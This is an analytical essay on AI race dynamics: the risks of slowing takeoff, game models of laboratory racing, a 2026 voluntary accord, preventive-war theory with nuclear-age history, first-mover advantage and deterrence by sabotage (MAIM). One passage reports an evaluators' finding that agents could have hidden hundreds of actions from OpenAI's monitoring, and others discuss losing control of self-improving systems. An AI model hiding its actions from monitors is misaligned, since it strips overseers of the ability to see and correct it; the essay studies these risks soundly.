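Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new step, but it also means longer exposure to the models that already exist. Suppose the only danger is a state hazard of 2 percent a month at every level of capability, before safety research reduces it. The first row of the table shows the chance of a catastrophe before the takeoff ends. In the second row, all the danger comes from training. It is spread evenly over a steady climb in capability and set to give the same risk as the first row at 18 months.

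| Source of danger | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Having models | 17% | 20% |
| Training stronger models | 17% | 11% |

In the first row, a longer takeoff leaves the danger of the first 18 months unchanged and adds another 18 months of smaller danger. In the second row, the number of steps stays the same, but most come later, when people know more about safety.

This result assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, for example because a very capable AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. If the final system stayed dangerous, a slow takeoff could be safer even without a step hazard, because developers would know more about safety when they reached that system. The state hazard might also grow with capability, which would be another reason to postpone the strongest models.

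The pauses of 2026 differ in which of the two kinds of danger they reduce. OpenAI reduced both in September when it stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. Anthropic is delaying the training of a stronger model while existing models stay in use, so its delay helps only by reducing the step hazard and by giving the company time to learn. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, which should help it learn more in that time.

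### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Each laboratory in Gan's model chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all of them. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning it.

Suppose the three laboratories are level and one considers a month's delay.

1. The delay costs it 0.25 percent of its expected value because it has to wait longer for its profits.
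2. It costs another 2.5 percent because the laboratory becomes less likely to win the prize.
3. If all three delayed by a month, the total hazard over the takeoff would fall by some amount V. If one delays, it falls by only V/3.
4. So the laboratory delays only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, which means that V is at least about 8.3 percent.

A common rule that delays everyone doesn't change anyone's odds of winning, and it achieves the whole reduction V. Another month of delay is worthwhile for the three together whenever V is at least 0.25 percent, so as a group they would accept much more delay than any of them would choose alone.

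| Three laboratories | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing for a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These numbers describe a scenario, and Gan states that they are not estimates. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, then chose the value of a head start that makes this an equilibrium. The 18 months is therefore an input to the model, and only the 69 months is a result. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a reduction of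 21 percentage points instead of 69.

The common rule also depends on the assumption that a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. The total is then almost 3,000 times as large after 69 months, so the laboratory can finish the takeoff with 0.06 percent of it. The model also leaves out foreign competitors. Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a rule that binds only American companies could hardly add 51 months. The version with a delay of at most a year is more realistic, and its chance of catastrophe is still 47 percent. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, similarly argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and would probably require an agreement with China.

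Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to 0.06 percent, the others reduce their research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If one laboratory slows only slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is more than three times the value each laboratory keeps without winning, but they speed up when it is less than three times that value. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result that rivals follow a careful firm therefore isn't robust across the two models.

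### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models with internal controls, have a team check those controls, use an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

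Gan concludes that the audits won't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much by speeding up. The audits could still reduce risk if they made the laboratories do more safety work. If they raised the share of computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the racing laboratories would feel safer and raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with about 4 percent for the same safety effort under a common rule. Gan doesn't model what auditors might discover, or how a government might respond to an alarming finding.

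In the model, the laboratories would not keep a promise about speed either, since each would gain by breaking it. A law could make such a promise binding, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay Congress had passed no such law. Competition law may also prevent a private agreement. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Nvidia, one of the Accord's signatories, has little reason to want a slowdown because it sells the chips that the laboratories train on. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with Amodei and Altman that the industry needs to slow down.

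### Conduct before a jump

The events of 2026 are good evidence of what laboratories can do. OpenAI can stop training its best models, search for weaknesses, and start again within two weeks. But in October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, and they had not verified the company's repairs. These facts would still matter after a jump in capability, although more capable agents would be harder to contain.

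The pauses are much weaker evidence about what laboratories would choose after a jump. They all happened while every company expected to release more models, and Lucas's argument implies that a company would follow a different rule if it expected the next system to decide who wins the race.

A jump could also end the pauses by carrying the companies too far past the safety threshold, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Another reason the pauses could end is that, in Gan's model, a shorter takeoff concentrates the danger in fewer months, so speeding up avoids more exposure to dangerous models. If the takeoff at the usual research share lasts 9 months instead of 18, and a head start is worth as much as before, the laboratories raise research from 50 to 95 percent of their computing power and finish in 7 months.

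A jump in capability might give one company a large lead, so the most useful evidence would be how a company with such a lead behaves. Anthropic is a partial example. It held back Mythos for four months when, by Amodei's account, it was several months ahead, and its policy since February makes a pause conditional on a significant lead. This gives some reason to expect caution if Anthropic jumped far ahead, but not if another laboratory did. If several laboratories made the jump together, none would have the lead that Anthropic's policy requires.

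## The commitment problem and preventive war

A laboratory that expects to fall behind can speed up or ask for regulation, but a state can also attack. A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. If the United States believed that China was a year away from a decisive advance in AI, it might consider bombing Chinese data centres while it was still stronger, and China might consider the same against American ones. The race models lack a real case of a new technology that threatened to shift power suddenly, but the early nuclear age provides one.

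### Why states fight when both lose by it

War destroys things that both sides value, so both could gain by agreeing in advance on roughly the division that the war would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they often don't. In his example, two players have to divide $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all of it. War is then worth $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. An explanation of war therefore has to show why two states can't find such a split or can't stick to it, and a state's expectation that it will win, or that it will decline, doesn't show this by itself.

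Fearon thought there were two good explanations. One is private information. States know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and they have reasons to lie about both. If both players in the example are sure they would win, each holds out for $80, and no split satisfies both. The other is a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some deal to war, but one of them would later gain by breaking it, and no higher authority can enforce it.

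Fearon also considered prizes that can't be divided, and many people think of superintelligence as one. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replied that such prizes don't explain war either. Two states with equal chances of winning could toss a coin for the prize, which would give them the same odds without the destruction. But the loser of the toss might fight anyway. So even if the race to build AGI has only one winner, whether it leads to war still depends on whether the rivals can make binding promises.

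Better information can prevent wars caused by uncertainty, but not wars caused by commitment problems. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. Britain went to war after it became more confident about his aims, because it was unwilling to concede enough to satisfy him.

### When a shift in power rules out every bargain

Suppose state A is declining and state B is rising. In every period they divide a prize worth 1, and both value a payoff next period at δ times the same payoff now. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize from then on, which is worth 1/(1 − δ). War causes a one-time loss of cA to A and cB to B. A wins with probability p if they fight now and with a lower probability p′ if they fight later. Both states know all of this.

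1. If A attacks now, it expects p/(1 − δ) − cA.
2. If A waits, the most that B can give it in this period is the whole prize, worth 1.
3. From the next period on, B could get (1 − p′)/(1 − δ) − cB by fighting, so B will never settle for less. This leaves A with at most p′/(1 − δ) + cB.
4. The best that A can hope for by waiting is therefore 1 + δ(p′/(1 − δ) + cB).
5. A attacks if the payoff in step 1 is larger than the payoff in step 4. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

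p − δp′ > (1 − δ)(1 + cA + δcB)

The left side is large when A's chance of winning is about to fall steeply, and the right side is large when war does a lot of damage. Let δ = 0.9, so the prize is worth 10 over all periods, and let p = 0.6 and cB = 0.5.

| Later chance p′ | Cost to A | Left side | Right side | A's payoff from attacking | A's best payoff from waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
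| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.195 | 5.5 | 5.95 | Bargain possible |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.195 | 5.5 | 2.35 | War |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.645 | 1 | 2.35 | Bargain possible |

In the second row, B would promise A a large share of the prize for many periods in return for peace. But A knows that B could get 8.5 by force from the next period on, so A has no reason to believe the promise. A attacks even though neither state has misjudged anything and both would have preferred a binding deal. As Fearon points out, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, so A has a reason to attack even if it believes B will never attack it.

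The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If A's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in ten equal steps, the left side never exceeds 0.105, and A can accept a slightly smaller share in each period. The final balance of power is the same as after a sudden fall, but only the sudden fall makes war unavoidable. This is why the argument seems so relevant to a sudden jump in AI capability.

When the condition fails, a bargain is possible, but the states may not reach one. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes all the demands and leaves its rival no better off than if they fought. Waiting is then worth only 5.05 to A in the first row of the table, so A attacks there too. In the third row, A gains nothing by attacking under either bargaining rule, though under Fearon's it is indifferent between attacking and waiting.

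Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, proved a more general form of the condition and showed that it explains conflict in models of different subjects. In one model, a temporarily weak government would like to avert a rebellion by giving rebels control of their region. The rebels expect the government to take that control back when it recovers, so they fight while they can. Similarly, in a model of coups, a poor majority can't commit to keeping taxes low for a rich elite once a crisis has passed. So the mechanism doesn't depend on a particular weapon, and a jump in AI capability could change p, p′ and both costs but couldn't refute the conditional result.

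Powell found the same mechanism in two other kinds of war. One comes from the advantage of striking first. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is a sudden shift in power. In the $100 example, no split is safe if A wins more than 70 percent of the time when it attacks first and less than 30 percent when B does. Fearon doubted that this alone has caused many wars. Even the European leaders of July 1914, who believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, had already lived at peace with the same weapons. This argument is reasonable for familiar weapons, but it would give little reason to expect peace if an AI system suddenly made a disabling first strike possible.

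The other kind of war is fought over concessions that themselves transfer power, such as strategic territory. The states in Fearon's model never fight if every small concession changes the balance only slightly, but they may fight if giving up a single mountain pass makes the rival's chance of winning jump. In one version, where war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, only a jump of at least 25 percentage points causes a war, though in another version any jump can be enough. A government might see the sale of advanced chips as this kind of concession if it thought the buyer was just short of AGI.

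### The American monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union didn't. American officials knew the monopoly would end, and some of them drew the conclusion in the second row of the table. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wrote in early 1946 that if any country other than a firm ally started to make atomic weapons, a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy that country's capacity to make them. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, favoured attacking the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening it with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

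Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"*, a history of the nuclear balance from 1949 to 1954, found that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly widespread. The military historian Gian Gentile notes that American leaders were often cryptic when they advocated it, because it violated the ideal of never striking first. Those who spoke plainly got into trouble. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, called for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government disowned his speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

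No order came, partly because the attack would probably have failed. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. According to the historian David Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in May 1949 that bombing seventy Soviet cities with atomic weapons would not be enough to win the war. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. So p was lower than one might expect from a monopoly, and cA was high.

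American officials also misjudged how much time they had. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. A government using that estimate to plan an attack just before the balance shifted would have attacked several years too late.

Discussion of preventive war continued after the Soviet test. Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the team that wrote the strategy paper NSC-68 in early 1950. According to the chapter "NSC-68" in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought war was a "considerably greater" prospect than it had been the previous autumn. Even so, NSC-68 rejected preventive war, partly because Nitze's team doubted that a first attack would force the Soviet government to surrender and partly because they thought most Americans would find it repugnant.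 The paper recommended a rapid military build-up instead.

In a 1953 letter to his Secretary of State, which Powell quotes, President Eisenhower accepted that the United States could deter the Soviet Union but worried about paying for deterrence indefinitely. He thought the cost might drive the country to war or dictatorship, and that it might then have a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment. Powell turned this into a second explanation for war, which doesn't require any shift in power. In its simplest form, at least one of two very patient states prefers to fight if a war would destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than they spend on arms. For example, if they spend 15 percent on arms, at least one would prefer a war that destroys 10 percent. Hydrogen bombs made a war with so little destruction much harder to imagine, and by early 1955 Eisenhower's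 official security policy explicitly rejected preventive war.

The absence of war in these years counts against the claim that a sudden shift in power is enough to cause one. It is weaker evidence about the formula, because a historian can always explain peace by assuming that the costs of war were high enough. Moral objections make the formula even harder to test, because they clearly influenced the decision and belong in cA, but nobody could have measured them in 1949.

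### China's bomb

The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it had far more weapons. In January 1963 the national security adviser told the head of the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the two issues foremost in President Kennedy's mind. The National Security Archive (2001) reports that Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing the programme or sending covert paramilitary teams against it. They also discussed military action with Taiwanese officials. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) gives the fullest account of these discussions.

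In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. Historians disagree about how serious Kennedy was. Burr and Richelson think he had joint action in mind, possibly military, while Lawrence Freedman thinks Kennedy had no specific plan and wasn't really pressing for a strike.

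The case against an attack was largely that a Chinese bomb would change little. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) describes a study that concluded that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry" between the two countries. The study forecast that China would continue to fight border wars and support revolutionaries, and it recommended no change in policy. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it favourably. According to the National Security Archive, a major State Department study of October 1963 also recognised that the bomb had military value to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory.

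These officials thought p′ would be close to p. If the American chance of winning a war fell from 0.95 to 0.90, the left side of the condition would be only 0.14, too small to make war unavoidable even at the low costs in the first row of the table. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. China tested one a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it used uranium, so a strike on the suspected plutonium plant might have left the real source of the explosive untouched.

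The political scientist Jack Levy argues that a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke an attack when it crosses an important military threshold, and that the nuclear threshold is the clearest example. He cites Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. In both cases Israel had few targets to hit, and the state it attacked had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

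### Why visible shifts rarely end in war

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro offered a more general explanation in *Known Unknowns* (2014). Most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm, though models of preventive war usually take the shift as given. A state that expects its rival to attack if it arms may decide not to. When the rival can fully observe whether the state is arming, the threat of war prevents the shift, and the rival has no reason to attack.

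In the example with δ = 0.9 and costs of 0.5, suppose that A and B divide the prize in proportion to their strength, so that B gets 0.4 in each period, or 4 in total. B could build a weapon that would reduce A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.1. If A saw B building it, A would attack, and B would expect only 3.5 from the war, so B does better not to build it.

If B can build the weapon in secret, it is tempted to, and A has to act on suspicion. If A doesn't attack and B isn't building the weapon, A gets 0.6 in each period, or 6 in total. If A doesn't attack and B is building it, A gets 0.6 now and 0.1 in each later period, which is worth 1.5. Attacking is worth 5.5 in either case. A therefore loses 0.5 by attacking when B isn't building the weapon and loses 4 by not attacking when B is, so it should attack whenever it thinks B is more than about 11 percent likely to be building it. This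 means A will sometimes attack a rival that isn't building the weapon. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which followed years of suspicion about weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

They also concluded that the better a preventive war works, the more it discourages states from arming, and so the more likely it is that a state under attack was not arming.

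The theory fits many of these cases, but not perfectly. Syria built its reactor in secret. Iraq's reactor of 1981 was no secret, since France had supplied it and international inspectors visited it, but Israel couldn't observe what Iraq intended to do with it. China's programme was also partly visible, and the threat of an American attack did not stop it, perhaps because the threat was never very credible. In the model, if an attack costs A 5 instead of 0.5, A gets only 1 from attacking and 1.5 from waiting, even when A is certain that B is arming. A therefore doesn't attack, and B can arm openly because there is no credible threat to discourage it.

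### How a jump in AI would enter the condition

The model depends on a shift in the chance of winning a war, which may lag well behind a shift in AI capability. A laboratory could train a much better AI model within weeks, but an army would need longer to build new weapons around it and learn to use them. If military power grew over ten years, the rivalry would look more like the fall in ten steps, and a bargain would be possible. If the new system could disable a rival's defences through computer networks as soon as it was running, the fall would be sudden. Predicting a preventive war over AGI therefore requires a forecast of how quickly AI turns into military power.

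AI development is also only partly visible. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is serving a chatbot or training a system for war. A better training method may leave no trace outside the laboratory. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, this partial visibility is dangerous because a rival can see enough to become suspicious but not enough to be reassured. And if a discontinuous jump surprised even the people who produced it, no government would have decided to cause it, so no threat could have persuaded a government to hold back.

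In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Jacob Stokes of CNAS has written that in some circumstances the American government should consider striking the data centres that run a Chinese AGI, possibly before China has finished building it.

Stopping a national AI programme would take much more than destroying a few buildings. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, in part because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The essay responds to a proposal to deter AI races by threatening sabotage,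 but the same objections apply to an attack meant to stop a rival's programme. The United States faced similar problems with the Soviet Union in 1949, when it had too few bombs and had misjudged when the Soviets would build their own.

War would do more damage than in any of the earlier cases. Neither the Soviet Union in 1948 nor China in 1964 could strike American cities with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China can now strike each other's cities. This puts them in the third row of the table, where even a steep and sudden decline doesn't make war unavoidable. A jump in AI could move them back to the second row if it made retaliation much less effective, for example by helping one side find the other's hidden missiles. Nuclear weapons are therefore a good reason to expect peace before a jump, but a weaker one after it.

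Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of a preventive war is low. They think war is more likely if a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it wants to prevent a rival from gaining one. The size of the shift doesn't explain the difference very well. With δ = 0.9, the left side of the condition is 0.45 for a state that expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.9 to 0.5, and 0.41 for one that expects it to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The expected damage from war might explain it better, since a state that already had AGI could expect to win quickly and suffer less. The United States let its monopoly on the atomic bomb expire, which is mildly reassuring, although that monopoly never gave it a way to win with few losses.

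Leaders' beliefs may matter more than the technology itself, because a leader who wrongly expects a jump has the same reason to attack as one who is right. The newsletter Import AI concluded from RAND's research on preventive attack that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, since telling leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power may help them prepare but also lowers their estimate of p′.

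### Promises that a rival can check

Fearon pointed out that a rising state may avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. In the example with low costs, war is unavoidable if A's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.1. If B could bind itself to a limit that kept A's chance at 0.45 or higher, a bargain would be possible, and at 0.45 B would still be the stronger state. But the limit works only if A can see that B is keeping to it.

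Inspection can solve that problem, but it can also make the inspected state less secure. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit arms because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. They find evidence for this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, describes the same difficulty for a new agreement, which would have to let rivals prove compliance without making them more vulnerable to espionage.

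The condition for war can represent both effects. Suppose B accepts a limit that keeps A's later chance of winning at 0.5. With p at 0.6, the left side is 0.15 and a bargain is possible. Now suppose the inspectors also learn where B keeps its most important equipment, which raises A's chance of winning to 0.7 until B can move the equipment. The left side rises to 0.25, and A attacks. B would probably foresee this and refuse to let the inspectors in.

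The trade-off looks severe for AI. Inspectors who count the chips in a data centre learn its location and size, which would be useful to an attacker, but not what the chips are computing. To find that out, they might need access to the software and the trained model, both of which a rival could steal. Contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues argue that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. One of their alternatives is an "AI cartel" meant to separate military from civilian uses. That separation would be hard to check, since the same model can write commercial software and look for weaknesses in a rival's networks.

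Better tools could ease the trade-off. A rival would learn much less from a device that reported only total computation than from a human inspector with a camera. AI systems might also make new kinds of commitment possible if they could read each other's code. However, an agreement made before a jump could end up limiting the wrong thing. Suppose two states cap the number of chips each may use, and one then finds a method that needs a tenth as many. Inspectors could truthfully report that it was obeying the cap while the balance of power moved against its rival.

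A state can also reduce its own reasons to attack without a promise from its rival. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whether or not it wins the race. In the model, this raises p′. If such defences kept A's later chance of winning at 0.45, they would do as much to prevent the war as a verified limit, and A could build them without B's consent. But they would have to work against weapons that nobody has seen yet, and A would have to trust them enough to wait instead of attacking.

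## First-mover advantage and deterrence by sabotage

Racing and preventive attack are most tempting when the first to build advanced AI gains a large, lasting advantage. The race models represent this first-mover advantage as a single number, such as the gap between A and B, but it depends on whether a lead in time becomes a lead in capability, whether that lead gives power over the rival, and whether the power lasts.

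### How a lead in time grows

If capability doubles every d months, a laboratory L months ahead of its rival is 2^(L/d) times as capable. A six-month lead makes it 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

A jump can therefore make the leader's capability advantage much larger without lengthening its lead in time. Suppose each developer's capability doubles every year until its AI systems take over its research, and then grows faster. The follower reaches that point six months after the leader, and its growth speeds up just as much. The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's.

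| New doubling time | At the speed-up | Three months later | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year (no change) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Six months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 |
| One month | 1.4 | 9.5 | 64 |
| One week | 1.4 | 9,700 | 67 million |

The ratio then stays the same while both laboratories keep doubling at the new speed, and it shrinks when growth slows. If the leader doubles monthly for a year and then returns to yearly doubling, the follower is back within a factor of 1.4 of the leader six months after the slowdown. The leader has its full 64-fold advantage for only six months. The last row is surely unrealistic, because chips, electricity and time for experiments would run short first.

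This arithmetic helps reconcile two views on whether any country will gain a large lead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one will, partly because China was only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a country whose AI systems did all their own research could leap far ahead of rivals that had been only months behind. Both could be right, because a six-month gap that is small at the old speed might be enormous at the new one. The value of being first therefore depends on how fast the transition goes, which nobody can measure from data collected before it.

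Theft could also shorten the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that AI companies can't currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. On a common five-level security scale, most experts place the companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take far more than a few months of work. If a rival stole the leading model and needed a month to put it to use, a six-month lead would become a one-month lead. With monthly doubling, the ratio would fall from 64 to 2.

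Theft may not be enough, though. China has less computing power than the United States, so it might run fewer copies of the same model and fall behind again. AI could also make theft harder if it helps defenders of computer networks more than attackers.

### From capability to lasting power

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for their holder to "achieve complete world domination".

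Bostrom argued that whether one AI project comes to dominate depends on how quickly AI improves. In earlier technological races, the runner-up was usually between a few months and a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, and the first American reached space less than a month after Yuri Gagarin. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, two projects would probably not make the transition at the same time. The first to finish could then use its AI to invent weapons, break into computer networks and stop its rivals from catching up. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably go through it together and none would dominate. For speeds in between, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

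Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead in AI capability would give a country dominance over its rival. A country with very advanced AI might well dominate one that had only today's systems, but the rival in a race would have systems slightly behind the leader's. They imagine AI progress as a series of levels, where dominance might require being at level 30 while the rival is at level 15. If each level doubled capability, the leader would have to be about 33,000 times as capable as the rival. A six-month lead would be that large only if capability doubled about every 12 days.

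Military power would probably also lag behind a jump in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that AI would quickly bring military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that advances in robotics would help factories build drones and other weapons, but have been comparatively slow.

Even a huge advantage may not let a country achieve what it wants. In an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but didn't achieve its political aims. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age technology, yet no outsiders have established lasting contact with them. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because the stronger side cared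 about casualties or had little to gain. They still show that changing how another society lives takes much more power than defeating its army.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* draws a related distinction between a decisive strategic advantage and an "overwhelming" one. A country with a decisive advantage could achieve its aims against any rival, but it might suffer painful losses, such as a few cities destroyed by surviving nuclear missiles. Only an overwhelming advantage would keep its losses small. The leader might therefore leave its rival alone, though the rival could hardly count on that.

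The engineer Eric Drexler thinks that no government can be confident of winning. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he lists tanks, machine guns, radar and small drones among the technologies that performed unexpectedly once a war began. Governments also don't know what their rivals have stolen. Chinese hackers spent years inside American infrastructure before anyone discovered them in 2023. Drexler sees this uncertainty as a reason for both sides to cooperate. If it became clear who was going to win, the expected loser might do something desperate, such as exploding a nuclear weapon high above the atmosphere to destroy electronics across a wide area. A jump in capability could make the winner clear, or at least convince a frightened government that its rival was going to win.

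A first-mover advantage also depends on someone remaining in control of the leading system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that rapid self-improvement, which could produce the largest lead, makes it more likely that no human group keeps control. A fast jump could therefore increase the advantage while making the country that built the system less likely to hold it.

Companies' hurry doesn't prove that hurrying benefits them. Suppose that a controlled system is worth 10 to its owner and 0 to the loser, while an uncontrolled one is worth −20 to everyone. A laboratory that hurries is certain to win but has only a 60 percent chance of keeping control, so its expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If both laboratories take their time, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the winner has a 90 percent chance of keeping control. Each laboratory's expected payoff is then 0.5 × 0.9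 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, which is higher than that of the certain winner who hurries.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their doubts by changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. A country initially gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because haste is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because dominance is uncertain. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

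This is true only in the strict sense. With the new payoffs, racing is as good as restraint against a careful rival (3 either way) and better against a racing one (1 rather than 0), so a country never loses by racing. Any further doubt about the prize would make restraint the better response to a careful rival and turn the game into a stag hunt. Without that further doubt, the case against racing depends partly on cooperation or deterrence.

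### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed such a form of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by covertly spoiling training runs and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. Because states would expect this response, none would try to gain dominance that way. In Tan's model a shared catastrophe cancels out of the decision to deploy, but a threat of sabotage would not, because only the leader would be sabotaged.

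Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates the argument as three premises and gives a rough probability for each. For simplicity, the United States is the leader and China the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
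3. If it does, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM accurately describes what states will do. Whether states should want it is a separate question that depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely extra time is to make AI safe, and how good a future shared with China would be.

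The main objection to the first premise is that even superintelligence may not defeat nuclear deterrence. Operators can disconnect the systems that command nuclear missiles from every outside network. A swarm of tiny drones sent to block the launch mechanisms would probably miss some, which could leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. China would then have less reason to fear being dominated. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country with superintelligence could keep inventing weapons faster than anyone else, so its rivals couldn't safely rely on any particular defence.

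MAIM also applies only to a middle range of speeds. Delaney observes that if progress is too slow, nobody gains a decisive advantage, and if it is too fast, China is caught by surprise. Suppose China needs three months to detect the speed-up in the earlier table and act on it. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is 1.7 times as capable by then and never more than twice as capable, so China has little reason to attack. If it doubles every month, the leader is 9.5 times as capable, and an attack might both work and seem worthwhile. If it doubles every week, the leader is 9,700 times as capable and may already be able to stop the attack.

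Hendrycks and Khoja think the real speed will be in that range. They say most projections give months to years for fully automated research to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks it could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that inspections could let states agree on an earlier limit with a wider safety margin. An earlier limit would help, but states would have to agree on it before they knew how fast the jump would be.

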